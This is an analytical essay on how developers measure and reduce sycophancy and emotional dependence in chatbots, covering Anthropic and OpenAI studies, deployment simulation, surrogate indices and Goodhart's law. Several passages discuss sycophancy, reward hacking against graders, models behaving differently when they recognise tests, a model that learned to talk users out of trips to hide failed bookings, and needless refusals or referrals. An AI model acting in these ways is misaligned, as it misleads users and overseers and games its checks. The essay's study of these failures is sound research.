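Anthropic combined synthetic scenarios with a written specification in its study of personal guidance. It sampled a million conversations and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out the 37,657 conversations, or about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, excluding requests for general information. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

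The sycophancy grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The rate of sycophancy was highest in conversations about spirituality, at 38%, compared with 9% overall. Anthropic chose to work on relationships, where the rate was 25%, because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. On the published figures, it accounted for about a third of them (12% of all conversations × 25% / 9%).

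The researchers then looked for a cause. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it.

These figures support only part of the diagnosis. If pushback has the same effect in every domain, the extra 6 points of pushback would add only about half a point of sycophancy (6% × 9 points). The gap to explain is about 18 points, because the rate was 25% in relationship conversations and must average roughly 7% in the other domains to produce 9% overall. Even if Claude had been sycophantic in every relationship conversation with pushback, those conversations would account for only 21 of the 25 points. The grader could also flag conversations with pushback for an extra reason, that Claude failed to keep its position. Anthropic mentions another likely influence,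 that Claude gets only one side of the story.

Pushback was still a reasonable target for training, because an assistant shouldn't give in to pressure on any topic. Anthropic identified the kinds of pushback that tended to produce sycophancy, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship scenarios around them.

One scenario could feature the man who quarrelled with his sister over a loan. Claude has suggested that she may remember the loan differently, and he answers with six more stories about her selfishness. Claude writes two replies. One might agree that she is exploiting him, while the other might acknowledge his frustration and point out that all seven stories come from him. A separate instance of Claude then grades each reply on how well it follows Claude's constitution. Anthropic does not explain how it turned the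 grades into changes to the model, but a common method is to make the higher-graded reply more likely. The researchers used the 25% figure to decide which scenarios to write, and it is not part of the training calculation.

Anthropic tested the new models on guidance conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It used its privacy-preserving tool to find these among conversations that users had shared by pressing the feedback button. Anthropic gave the new model part of each conversation, with the earlier replies presented as its own, and had it continue. This technique, called prefilling, makes it harder for Claude to change course because it tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and sycophancy also fell across personal guidance as a whole. Claude Mythos Preview, trained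 with the same kind of data, improved too.

### What the halved rate shows

Anthropic can't say how much the new scenarios contributed, because it did not train a version of Opus 4.7 without them. Sycophancy also fell in other domains, which the company describes as generalisation from the relationship data, but an unrelated change between the two generations could have reduced it in every domain. A drop only in relationship conversations would have been stronger evidence that the scenarios worked.

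The missing experiment would need few conversations. If one copy of the model were sycophantic in 25% of ordinary relationship conversations and another in 12.5%, about 150 conversations per copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The invented tram trial needed 25,000 people per group because its effect was tiny and appeared only in people's opinions. The main obstacle to the missing experiment is the cost of training a second copy of a large model.

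The choice of test conversations also affects the scores. If two models each fail on 5% of prompts, but on entirely different ones, a test built from the first model's failures would give the first model 0% and the second 100%. Anthropic built its test from the failures of earlier Claude models, which may have given Opus 4.7 an advantage over those models. People who press a feedback button may also have more striking conversations than people who don't.

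Results also vary with the kind of test. In earlier work, Anthropic gave its Claude 4.5 models a broader set of old conversations to continue. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%, although all three had scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations with another Claude model. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushback, which could feel excessive to users, and says it reduced the tendency to push back in Opus 4.5. A model with a lower sycophancy score may therefore be less warm, and the halved rate alone doesn't show whether this happened with Opus 4.7.

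Claude models did the grading throughout. Sonnet 4.5 labelled the original conversations, and an instance of Claude graded the training replies. If Claude tends to overlook some polite form of flattery, training wouldn't remove that flattery and the test wouldn't count it. Anthropic staff checked a small subset of the grades by hand, using conversations that users had given them permission to read.

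Anthropic adds that Claude's users don't represent the wider population, and that transcripts don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or who they would have asked instead. It proposes to follow up with people through its interview tool. A simpler next step would be to run the original grader on a new sample of relationship conversations with Opus 4.7, which would at least show whether the 25% figure had fallen in ordinary use.

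### OpenAI's changes for sensitive conversations

OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to signs of crisis and dependence, which its classifiers had found in a fraction of a percent of users each week. The company defined the possible harms, measured them, checked its definitions with outside experts, changed the model and product, and then measured again in live traffic. It wrote detailed guides, called taxonomies, describing good and bad replies in each area. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's.

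OpenAI released the new version of GPT‑5 on 3 October 2025. The live-traffic and automated results below compare it with the 15 August version, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT‑4o.

| Area | Fall in undesired replies, live traffic | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | Acceptable replies, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
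| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The live-traffic figures are the most useful, because they cover what users received. But OpenAI had no control group, and it changed other things around the same time. It rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It attributes the fall in the figure for suicide and self-harm to the new safeguards and the new model together. The same taxonomies guided both training and measurement, so a mistake in them would affect both. The clinicians provide a partly separate check, although any two of them agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies.

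These figures all measure what ChatGPT wrote. An 80% fall in replies that encourage reliance doesn't show that fewer people depend on ChatGPT, or that those who do are happier.

The automated tests illustrate the problem of building a test from past failures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built them around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Unacceptable replies on the new tests fell by 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance, compared with 65% and 80% in live traffic. The addendum also reports that most safety scores improved in areas the update did not target, but that the rate of false answers on a set of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. A gate should therefore cover more than the behaviour a developer set out to fix.

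OpenAI has since used what it calls safety summaries to address risks of self-harm and violence that become clear only over time. In internal tests on everyday chats, the company found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without the summaries, so ratings from such chats would have given it no reason to add them.

### Tests built from ordinary traffic

A developer can avoid the bias towards past failures by drawing test conversations at random. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. A program picks a user's message at random from recent conversations with the current model and deletes everything after it. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for a particular fault. The share of flagged replies forecasts how often the new model will show that fault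 in use. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on live traffic to check the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT‑5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. They left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attachments.

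In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that models had failed on before, did so in 7, about as often as guessing would. This is a strong reason not to assume that a model that scores better on hard cases will also do better in ordinary use.

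According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast of a fault's rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The company has used the results in decisions about mitigations and releases. The forecasts for GPT‑5.4 were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, and one forecast was 21 times too low. The method can't measure faults that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still needs deliberately difficult tests for rare and severe faults.

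Another advantage of random conversations is that models seldom recognise them as tests. An assistant that recognises a sycophancy test might be candid only during the test. When the researchers asked GPT‑5.2 to tell evaluations from real use, it classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

Outsiders can try something similar with public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The rates of misalignment in these replies were typically within a factor of three of those in live traffic, which is too coarse to confirm a developer's claim to have halved a fault. Williams and colleagues found that comparing two models on the same conversations, which should cancel some of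 the error, identified the better model only 64% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge, and concede that it may have favored OpenAI's own models.

Developers have to keep measuring a problem after they fix it, as emotional reliance shows. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT‑5.4 would encourage unhealthy dependence in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, slightly below the 12.6 for GPT‑5.2, but the rate in live traffic was 32.1. OpenAI had added emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests a few months earlier, although the models compared here were its slower "Thinking" models, not the default model it had retrained in October.

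The rise is probably too large to be sampling error, but at such low rates it could partly reflect a different mix of users or more false alarms from the grader. The rise may not have appeared in the simulation because the simulation tests only one new reply at the end of a conversation with the older model, so it would not show a habit that builds up over twenty replies. However, when the researchers simulated several replies in a row in early experiments, it made no meaningful difference to their estimates.

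## How long does it take for a finding to reach a model?

OpenAI needed only live traffic and a grader to find that GPT‑5.4 encouraged dependence more often than forecast. To learn whether users had become more dependent, OpenAI would have to follow them for months, and it might have replaced the model by then.

### Stages of delay

Published dates give a rough idea of how long each stage takes.

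| Stage | Documented case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The effect builds up | Gap between the two surveys of Anthropic's wellbeing panel | 6 months |
| Collecting conversations | Main sample of the disempowerment study | 1 week |
| Refining questions and reviewing privacy | Anthropic's pilot with outside groups, from its start to the sampling period | About 2 to 3 months |
| Analysis and writing | Disempowerment study; outside groups | 40 days; about 60 days |
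| Changing the model | OpenAI's August and October 2025 versions of GPT‑5 | 7 weeks between versions |
| Measuring again | OpenAI's check of replies in live traffic | Under 4 weeks |

The 40 days run from the last conversation in the disempowerment sample, on 19 December 2025, to the day Anthropic published the results, 28 January 2026. How long Anthropic's researchers spent designing the graders beforehand is unknown, as is when OpenAI started work on its October version.

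A developer could prepare its questions while the effect builds up. If it then had to wait another six months to see whether users were better off, the whole loop would take about 15 months (26 + 1 + 6 + 7 + 26 weeks). Models change much faster than that. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the December conversations for the disempowerment study, and by the end of April 2026 Anthropic had reached Opus 4.7.

Most of the 15 months is spent waiting for users to change, once before the fix and once after. If a grader can recognise the fault in a reply, neither wait is necessary, so the loop takes about four months on the same figures.

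### The timing of the guidance study

Anthropic's study of personal guidance looks like a much faster case. The study sampled conversations from March and April 2026, and on 30 April Anthropic reported that the research had shaped the training of Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The sample can't have been complete before 1 April, which left at most 29 days to classify the conversations, trace the sycophancy to pushback, write the scenarios, train two models, test them and publish.

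This order of events is possible if the researchers started on the March conversations, which would have given them up to 60 days, and added the scenarios late in training. It seems more likely that an earlier or partial analysis guided the training and the published percentages come from a fuller sample. The training dates are unknown, so this case can't show how quickly a population statistic reaches a model. If Opus 4.7 came out before the sampling ended, the sample may include conversations with it.

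### Claude changed during the wellbeing panel

Anthropic says the Claude Code sample that METR studied, from April and May, was chosen to span a model release, so at least one new Claude model came out between the panel's March and September surveys. The models each participant used are unknown.

Claude also became less sycophantic. HuffPost Greece reports that in the spring, 8% of women's conversations in the study contained flattering replies, compared with 2.6% of men's. By September the figures had fallen to 1% and 0.5%. The newspaper gives no sample sizes, so the figures may be imprecise, especially those for September.

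People who answered both surveys had therefore been using an assistant that changed in between, which makes the fall in their capabilities scores harder to interpret. If Claude had become less free with praise for people's work, some of them might have rated themselves lower without losing any skill. The panel's data could partly test this. Flattery fell by 7 percentage points in women's conversations and about 2 in men's, so if this explanation is right, women's scores should have fallen more than men's.

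The fall in flattery is also the closest thing available to a repeat of the guidance study in ordinary use. The result is encouraging, but it comes from paid volunteers and covers more than relationship advice. Changes in what the volunteers talked about, or in who stayed in the panel, could explain some of the fall.

### Estimating a late effect from an early one

Developers can shorten the wait by using a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for the later outcome. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop on surrogates with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms care about results over several months or a year, but most of their experiments last two weeks or less. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a chatbot.

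The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the outcome itself, scaled up if the effect is likely to grow. In a precedent from Google, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) described long experiments on how people learn to ignore or notice search advertisements. The effects of showing more or fewer advertisements followed a simple curve that rose steeply and then levelled off.

A company that knows the shape of such a curve can estimate the final effect from a short trial. If h is the half-life, meaning the time an effect takes to reach half its final size, the share visible after t days is

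1 − 2^(−t/h)

Workshop participants estimated that ranking changes take about a month to have half their final effect on daily social media use. With that half-life, a 14-day trial would show 28% of the final effect, so the company would multiply its result by 3.6. But Google had to run long experiments to learn how its effects grew over time, and on mobile phones they were still growing after many weeks.

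### The surrogate index

Athey and colleagues combine several early measures into one prediction, called a surrogate index. In simplified form, the method that *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

effect = E[μ(S, X) | new version] − E[μ(S, X) | old version]

E means an average, Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measures, and X is what the developer knew about each person beforehand. The developer estimates μ from earlier users whose late outcomes it knows. It then runs a short randomised trial and uses μ to predict the late outcome in each group.

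Suppose a developer followed 5,000 users of an older assistant for six months. It found that their loneliness at the end, on a scale from 1 to 4, was on average

2.5 − 0.10 × (evenings a week with other people) + 0.05 × (weekly hours of late-night chatting)

with both quantities measured in the second week. The developer then tests a new version for two weeks. Users of the old version average 3.0 evenings and 2.0 hours, which predicts a loneliness score of 2.30. Users of the new version average 3.2 evenings and 1.6 hours, which predicts 2.26. The estimated effect after six months is −0.04, and the developer has it after two weeks.

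The approach has worked well for business outcomes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, effects estimated with an index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Sigerson and colleagues also cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which also covers 200 Netflix experiments, argues that the benefit of running more short tests probably outweighs the loss of reliability. This trade-off is less suitable for a developer deciding how its assistant should answer people in crisis than for a streaming service.

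Wellbeing may also be harder to predict than revenue. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, the gap in wellbeing right after the chat had nearly disappeared by follow-up, so anyone relying on the early score would have overestimated the harm.

### How a surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse

The index assumes that the new version affects the late outcome only through the early measures. Suppose the new version gets people to bed earlier but also takes their side in family quarrels, and the resulting rifts add 0.10 to their loneliness by the sixth month. The true effect is then +0.06, but the index still gives −0.04.

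Confounding can also reverse the result. Late-night chatting might predict loneliness only because lonely people stay up late. If the chats comforted them, and each weekly hour lowered loneliness by 0.08, cutting 0.4 hours would raise it by about 0.03. The extra evenings with other people would lower it by only 0.02, so the new version would leave people slightly lonelier. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a commercial example of this surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement rises but fewer customers stay long term.

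Workshop participants thought the effects of a change rarely reversed over time, but changes to content quality were one of the exceptions. Facebook once gave quality less weight when ranking posts for a random group of users, who saw more clickbait as a result. They were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months.

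Flattery from a chatbot may work like clickbait, since people often enjoy it at first. If so, early approval of sycophantic responses is especially likely to mislead a developer.

### Why a new model can break the prediction

The index also assumes that the relationship between early and late measures stays the same. In the loneliness example, the developer learned the formula from users of an older assistant. If that assistant flattered people and the new one doesn't, an hour of late-night chatting may have a different effect. A formula learned from Anthropic's panel in the spring of 2026 could therefore have been out of date by September. Sigerson and colleagues say that even simple early measurements can perform poorly when a company radically changes a product, and a new model can be such a change.

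A short trial also gives people only a short exposure. The index in the example predicts how two weeks with the new assistant would affect people six months later, but after a full release they would use it for all six months. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023) addresses this with reinforcement learning methods that estimate the long-term value of a continuing policy.

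Workshop participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments rather than from ordinary usage records, because the records are open to confounding. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, estimates from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. But few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn from, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. Assistant developers could start long-term experiments now and use the results to check the surrogates for later models.

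### Faster checks and the effects they miss

Simulated users can reveal some faults before anyone has used a model. In August 2026, Transluce, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, published a test of 77 model variants that simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in a mental health crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggled with less clear cases, such as roleplay about suicide. Transluce made the simulations more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real users seek mental health support. Aggregate findings can therefore improve a fast test even when they arrive too late to change the model they describe.

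These conversations averaged about 20 messages. A longer simulation might reveal an assistant that gradually gives in, but it couldn't show whether real users neglect their friends or lose skills.

Releasing a model to a small group of users first can reveal a sudden rise in complaints or flagged replies before everyone has it. But if an effect has a half-life of a month, a one-week release shows only 15% of it. The developer also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update looked good because it measured what users liked.

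OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o four days after that release started. Withdrawing a release that quickly limits the damage from a fault that appears at once, but it can't repair a relationship that someone has already ended. Withdrawing a release after several months can also cause harm, since some users grieve when a companion's personality changes, as Boles reports.

Slow harm may never cause the sudden change that would prompt a withdrawal. For example, a trainee bookkeeper might still be able to find errors in her accounts after two weeks with an assistant. If beliefs converge over several generations of models, as the Lock-in Hypothesis predicts, even a six-month trial of one model could miss most of the effect.

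## How can a developer act on a population measure without corrupting it?

Even a timely finding can mislead a developer that starts to optimise for it. Suppose an automated grader reads users' recent conversations and flags 1.0% of users as emotionally dependent on an assistant. The developer makes lowering this rate a company goal, and a year later it is 0.6%. The drop could mean that fewer users are dependent or that the rate no longer measures dependence.

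In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control events. Goodhart's law is now better known in a simpler form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### Four ways a dependence rate can stop working

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms. All four could affect the dependence rate.

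The regressional mechanism comes from noise, because choosing the best score also means choosing lucky errors. Suppose the developer tries 20 versions of a model on 10,000 users each. The true rates vary around 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and sampling error adds about another 0.1. The best of the 20 will typically measure about 0.74%. If m is the measured rate and V stands for variance, the true rate to expect is

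1.0% + (m − 1.0%) × V_true / (V_true + V_error)

The two variances are equal here, so the expected true rate is 0.87%, and the expected improvement is half the measured one. Measuring the winning version again on new users would correct for the sampling error, but not for a mistake that the grader makes every time.

In the extremal mechanism, optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship between measure and goal. Among today's models, a slightly less affectionate assistant may well have fewer dependent users, but that is little evidence about an extremely cold one, which might leave isolated people with nobody to talk to. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment was strongest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, so anyone who had tested only the lower levels would have predicted the wrong result for the highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019)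 argues that this mechanism is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

The causal mechanism applies when the developer changes something that correlates with dependence but doesn't cause it. For example, loneliness might cause both late-night chatting and dependence. If the grader treats late-night chats as a sign of dependence and the developer shuts the assistant down at midnight, the measured rate will fall but users will be as lonely as before. Manheim and Garrabrant also include direct manipulation of the measure, as when a teacher changes pupils' marks. A developer could do the same by raising the grader's threshold.

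The adversarial mechanism involves other people with goals of their own. A product manager whose bonus depends on the rate could move romantic roleplay to a separate app that the grader doesn't cover. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story, possibly a legend, that when the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras so they could kill them and collect it. Training a model can have a similar effect without any intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever lowers the score.

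### How much optimisation a measure can take

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise against a preference model before the results get worse. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" preference model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked its replies with the gold model.

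At first, both scores rose. After a certain point, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score R well:

best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the model's replies have changed from the original. The coefficient α sets how much each unit of d improves the replies early on, and β sets how quickly the proxy's mistakes cancel that improvement. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-N sampling gives a gold score of 0.8 at d = 1 and a peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5. The score then falls to 0.8 at d = 4 and to zero at d = 5, where the replies are no better than before optimisation.

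Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-N from experiments with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, because the optimised replies no longer resemble those the proxy learned from. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what people choose and what is good for them, since it treats the gold model's choices as correct by definition.

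Later work has found the same rise and fall in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate preference model. Correcting for the length of replies did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern in training with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a grader. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science test, the gold score fell much more steeply, dropping 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

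Training a proxy on more comparisons helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the basic experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, the results were also consistent with growth in line with log M. Aouad and colleagues used no human preferences, and they selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a model.

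Whether the gold score levels off or falls may depend on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that further optimisation can be either useless or harmful, depending on how common such errors are. A grader that is always slightly wrong about dependence is therefore less dangerous than one that is usually right but gives a perfect score to a few very harmful replies, because heavy optimisation will push the model towards those replies.

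These experiments scored single replies, mostly using another model as the ground truth. Their results suggest that a dependence rate would probably also become unreliable if optimized hard enough, but not how much optimization that would take.

### When the rate falls because people leave

A population rate can also improve because the population has changed. Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10,000 are dependent. The developer releases a colder model. It drives away 4,000 of the dependent users, who move to a companionship app and are just as dependent there. It also drives away 40,000 others who found it unpleasant.

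| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000,000 | 956,000 |
| Dependent users | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Measured rate | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| Dependent people among the original million | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The rate fell by more than a third without anyone being helped, because 40% of dependent users left, compared with 4% of the others. The same thing happens whenever dependent users are more likely to leave than everyone else. A better grader could not prevent the error, because every label in the example is correct.

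In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, a two-week break from AI made people less lonely, so some of the 4,000 might recover if they gave up chatbots altogether. But the developer can't tell from its records whether someone who stopped writing has recovered or moved to another app.

### Hidden cues, silent users and needless referrals

A model can also learn to avoid the words a grader looks for. If the grader penalises pet names and phrases such as "I'll miss you", training may replace them with "Most people wouldn't understand this the way we do", which could encourage dependence just as much. Suppose 2.0% of replies encourage dependence and the grader catches 80% of them, for a measured rate of 1.6%. If, after training, 1.9% of replies encourage dependence and the grader catches 30% of them, the measured rate is 0.57%. It has fallen by 64%, while the true rate has fallen by only 5%. Williams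 and colleagues saw something similar when a model that could no longer lie to simulated users about failed bookings learned to talk them out of their trips.

Users may also change what they write. Someone who tells an assistant "I don't know what I'd do without you" and gets a paragraph about healthy boundaries in reply may not say it again. If 80% of the 10,000 dependent users reveal their feelings at first and only 40% do so later, the measured rate halves even though all of them are still dependent. This false gain is especially harmful because the assistant can't help with distress that users no longer mention.

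Finally, an assistant can lower the rate by refusing personal conversations or sending everyone to a professional. Ewa, the bakery owner who wanted to cut Tomasz's hours, might mention that she feels awful about it and get a helpline number instead of a message to send him. If 1,000 of 100,000 personal conversations call for a referral and the assistant gives one in 30,000 of them, at least 29,000 of those referrals are unnecessary. A grader that checks only for encouragement of dependence would give all of those replies full marks.

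### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Social media companies have tried to use measures of wellbeing to guide their decisions for longer than chatbot developers have. Fortune (2018) reported that in January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told his product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and to help people have "more meaningful social interactions". He cited research that passive consumption was worse for people than contact with friends and family, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

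The company then had to quantify "meaningful". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe the resulting scoring system from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. According to CNN, Facebook built the first version in just over a month, and someone asked in an internal note how anyone could set the weights rigorously in that time. A spokeswoman told CNN that the company had done significant research and tested various versions.

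Zuckerberg got some of what he wanted. Time spent on Facebook fell, the decline in comments slowed, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Publishers noticed that a furious argument among strangers can earn a post as many comments as a birth announcement. The head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

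The proxy failed in at least two of the ways Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Comments were an imperfect sign of a meaningful interaction from the start, and publishers and parties then produced posts to attract them. The evidence for this is fairly good because it comes from Facebook's own surveys and staff, though BuzzFeed and the parties had their own reasons to complain about an algorithm that affected their reach.

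Evidence of wider political effects is weaker. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019) reports data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles on divisive topics had become more prominent. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers a study of local US parties. The researchers thought the change might have doubled shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones, but said the cause was difficult to establish. Facebook replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. That is a fair objection to blaming the algorithm for polarisation in general, but it doesn't explain why users rated their feeds lower within months.

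Experiments give some support to this worry. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter and found that its engagement-based ranking amplified hostile posts about political opponents, compared with a chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining personalised rankings with rewards for engagement increased polarisation.

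Facebook could have repaired its score for meaningful social interactions (MSI) sooner. Its staff found that giving less weight to predicted reshares reduced false content, and in spring 2020 the company made that change for civic and health posts. When the staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to an internal memo, he said the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook would therefore have rejected a correction to the faulty score if it materially lowered that score.

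### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

YouTube has changed its main measure twice. YouTube says that clicks rewarded misleading titles, so it added watch time in 2012, and views immediately dropped by 20%. But people also spend hours on videos they later regret, so it asks a sample of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five. A model predicts the ratings of viewers who weren't asked.

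Surveys are harder to manipulate than clicks because the platform chooses at random whom to ask. The least reliable step is predicting people's answers in order to rank content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from several platforms, one of which reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. In a simple statistical model with that correlation, videos whose predicted rating is two standard deviations above average would have actual ratings averaging only 0.4 standard deviations above, so a platform that ranks by such predictions is mostly ranking by their errors.

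Even so, ranking with survey data seems to work better than ranking on engagement alone. In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta claims that a ranking model trained on surveys significantly improved satisfaction. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, report that a survey-based signal improved engagement, retention and content quality on a social media platform. Their experiment lasted 14 days, too short to show whether creators would learn to exploit the new signal.

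Users can also be satisfied without being well informed. Arab News reported concerns that YouTube's satisfaction measure could trap people in bubbles of misinformation and like-minded opinion.

### Diagnosing without rewarding

The simplest safeguard is to use the population rate only to find problems and keep it out of the training reward. Anthropic did this when it found that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations and wrote synthetic scenarios to correct the behaviour. The model can't learn to exploit a number that never affects its reward, so this guards against hidden cues and heavy optimisation of the measure.

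This method is slow because people have to work out the cause and design a remedy each time. A company can also still end up selecting on the measure if it tries remedy after remedy and keeps whichever model has the lowest rate, as in the example with 20 versions. Anthropic tested the method on language models, but only to see whether a finding can guide training. It did not train a second model directly on the rate for comparison.

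### Separate graders and changing tests

A developer can train with one grader and measure with another, so that the second may catch replies that avoid the first one's cues. In language model experiments by Gao and colleagues, only the scores from a separate gold model showed that the replies were getting worse. A second grader costs money to build and check, and it adds little if it misses the same problems as the first, which is likely when both are versions of the same model. Human readers or users' own answers to a questionnaire would be more independent.

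The developer can also keep some measures secret from the training team or change them regularly. YouTube holds back some survey answers to check its predictions. This can detect a poor prediction but not a poor survey question. When a model is trained on a rubric, *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the list of criteria at each step, so the model never optimises exactly the same list twice. The paper presents this as a way to reduce reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better, and tests it on models with up to 8 billion parameters. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

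Frequent changes to a measure make it hard to follow a trend. If the dependence questionnaire changes every quarter, the developer cannot tell whether dependence fell over the year. The developer therefore needs at least one measure that stays the same and never influences training or release decisions, which requires managers not to act on it even when it would be useful.

A developer can also retrain the preference model on fresh human feedback. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a new proxy, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k, if the coefficients stay constant. The extra rounds would reduce extremal errors but not regressional ones. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but by less each time.

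### Several measures with limits on each

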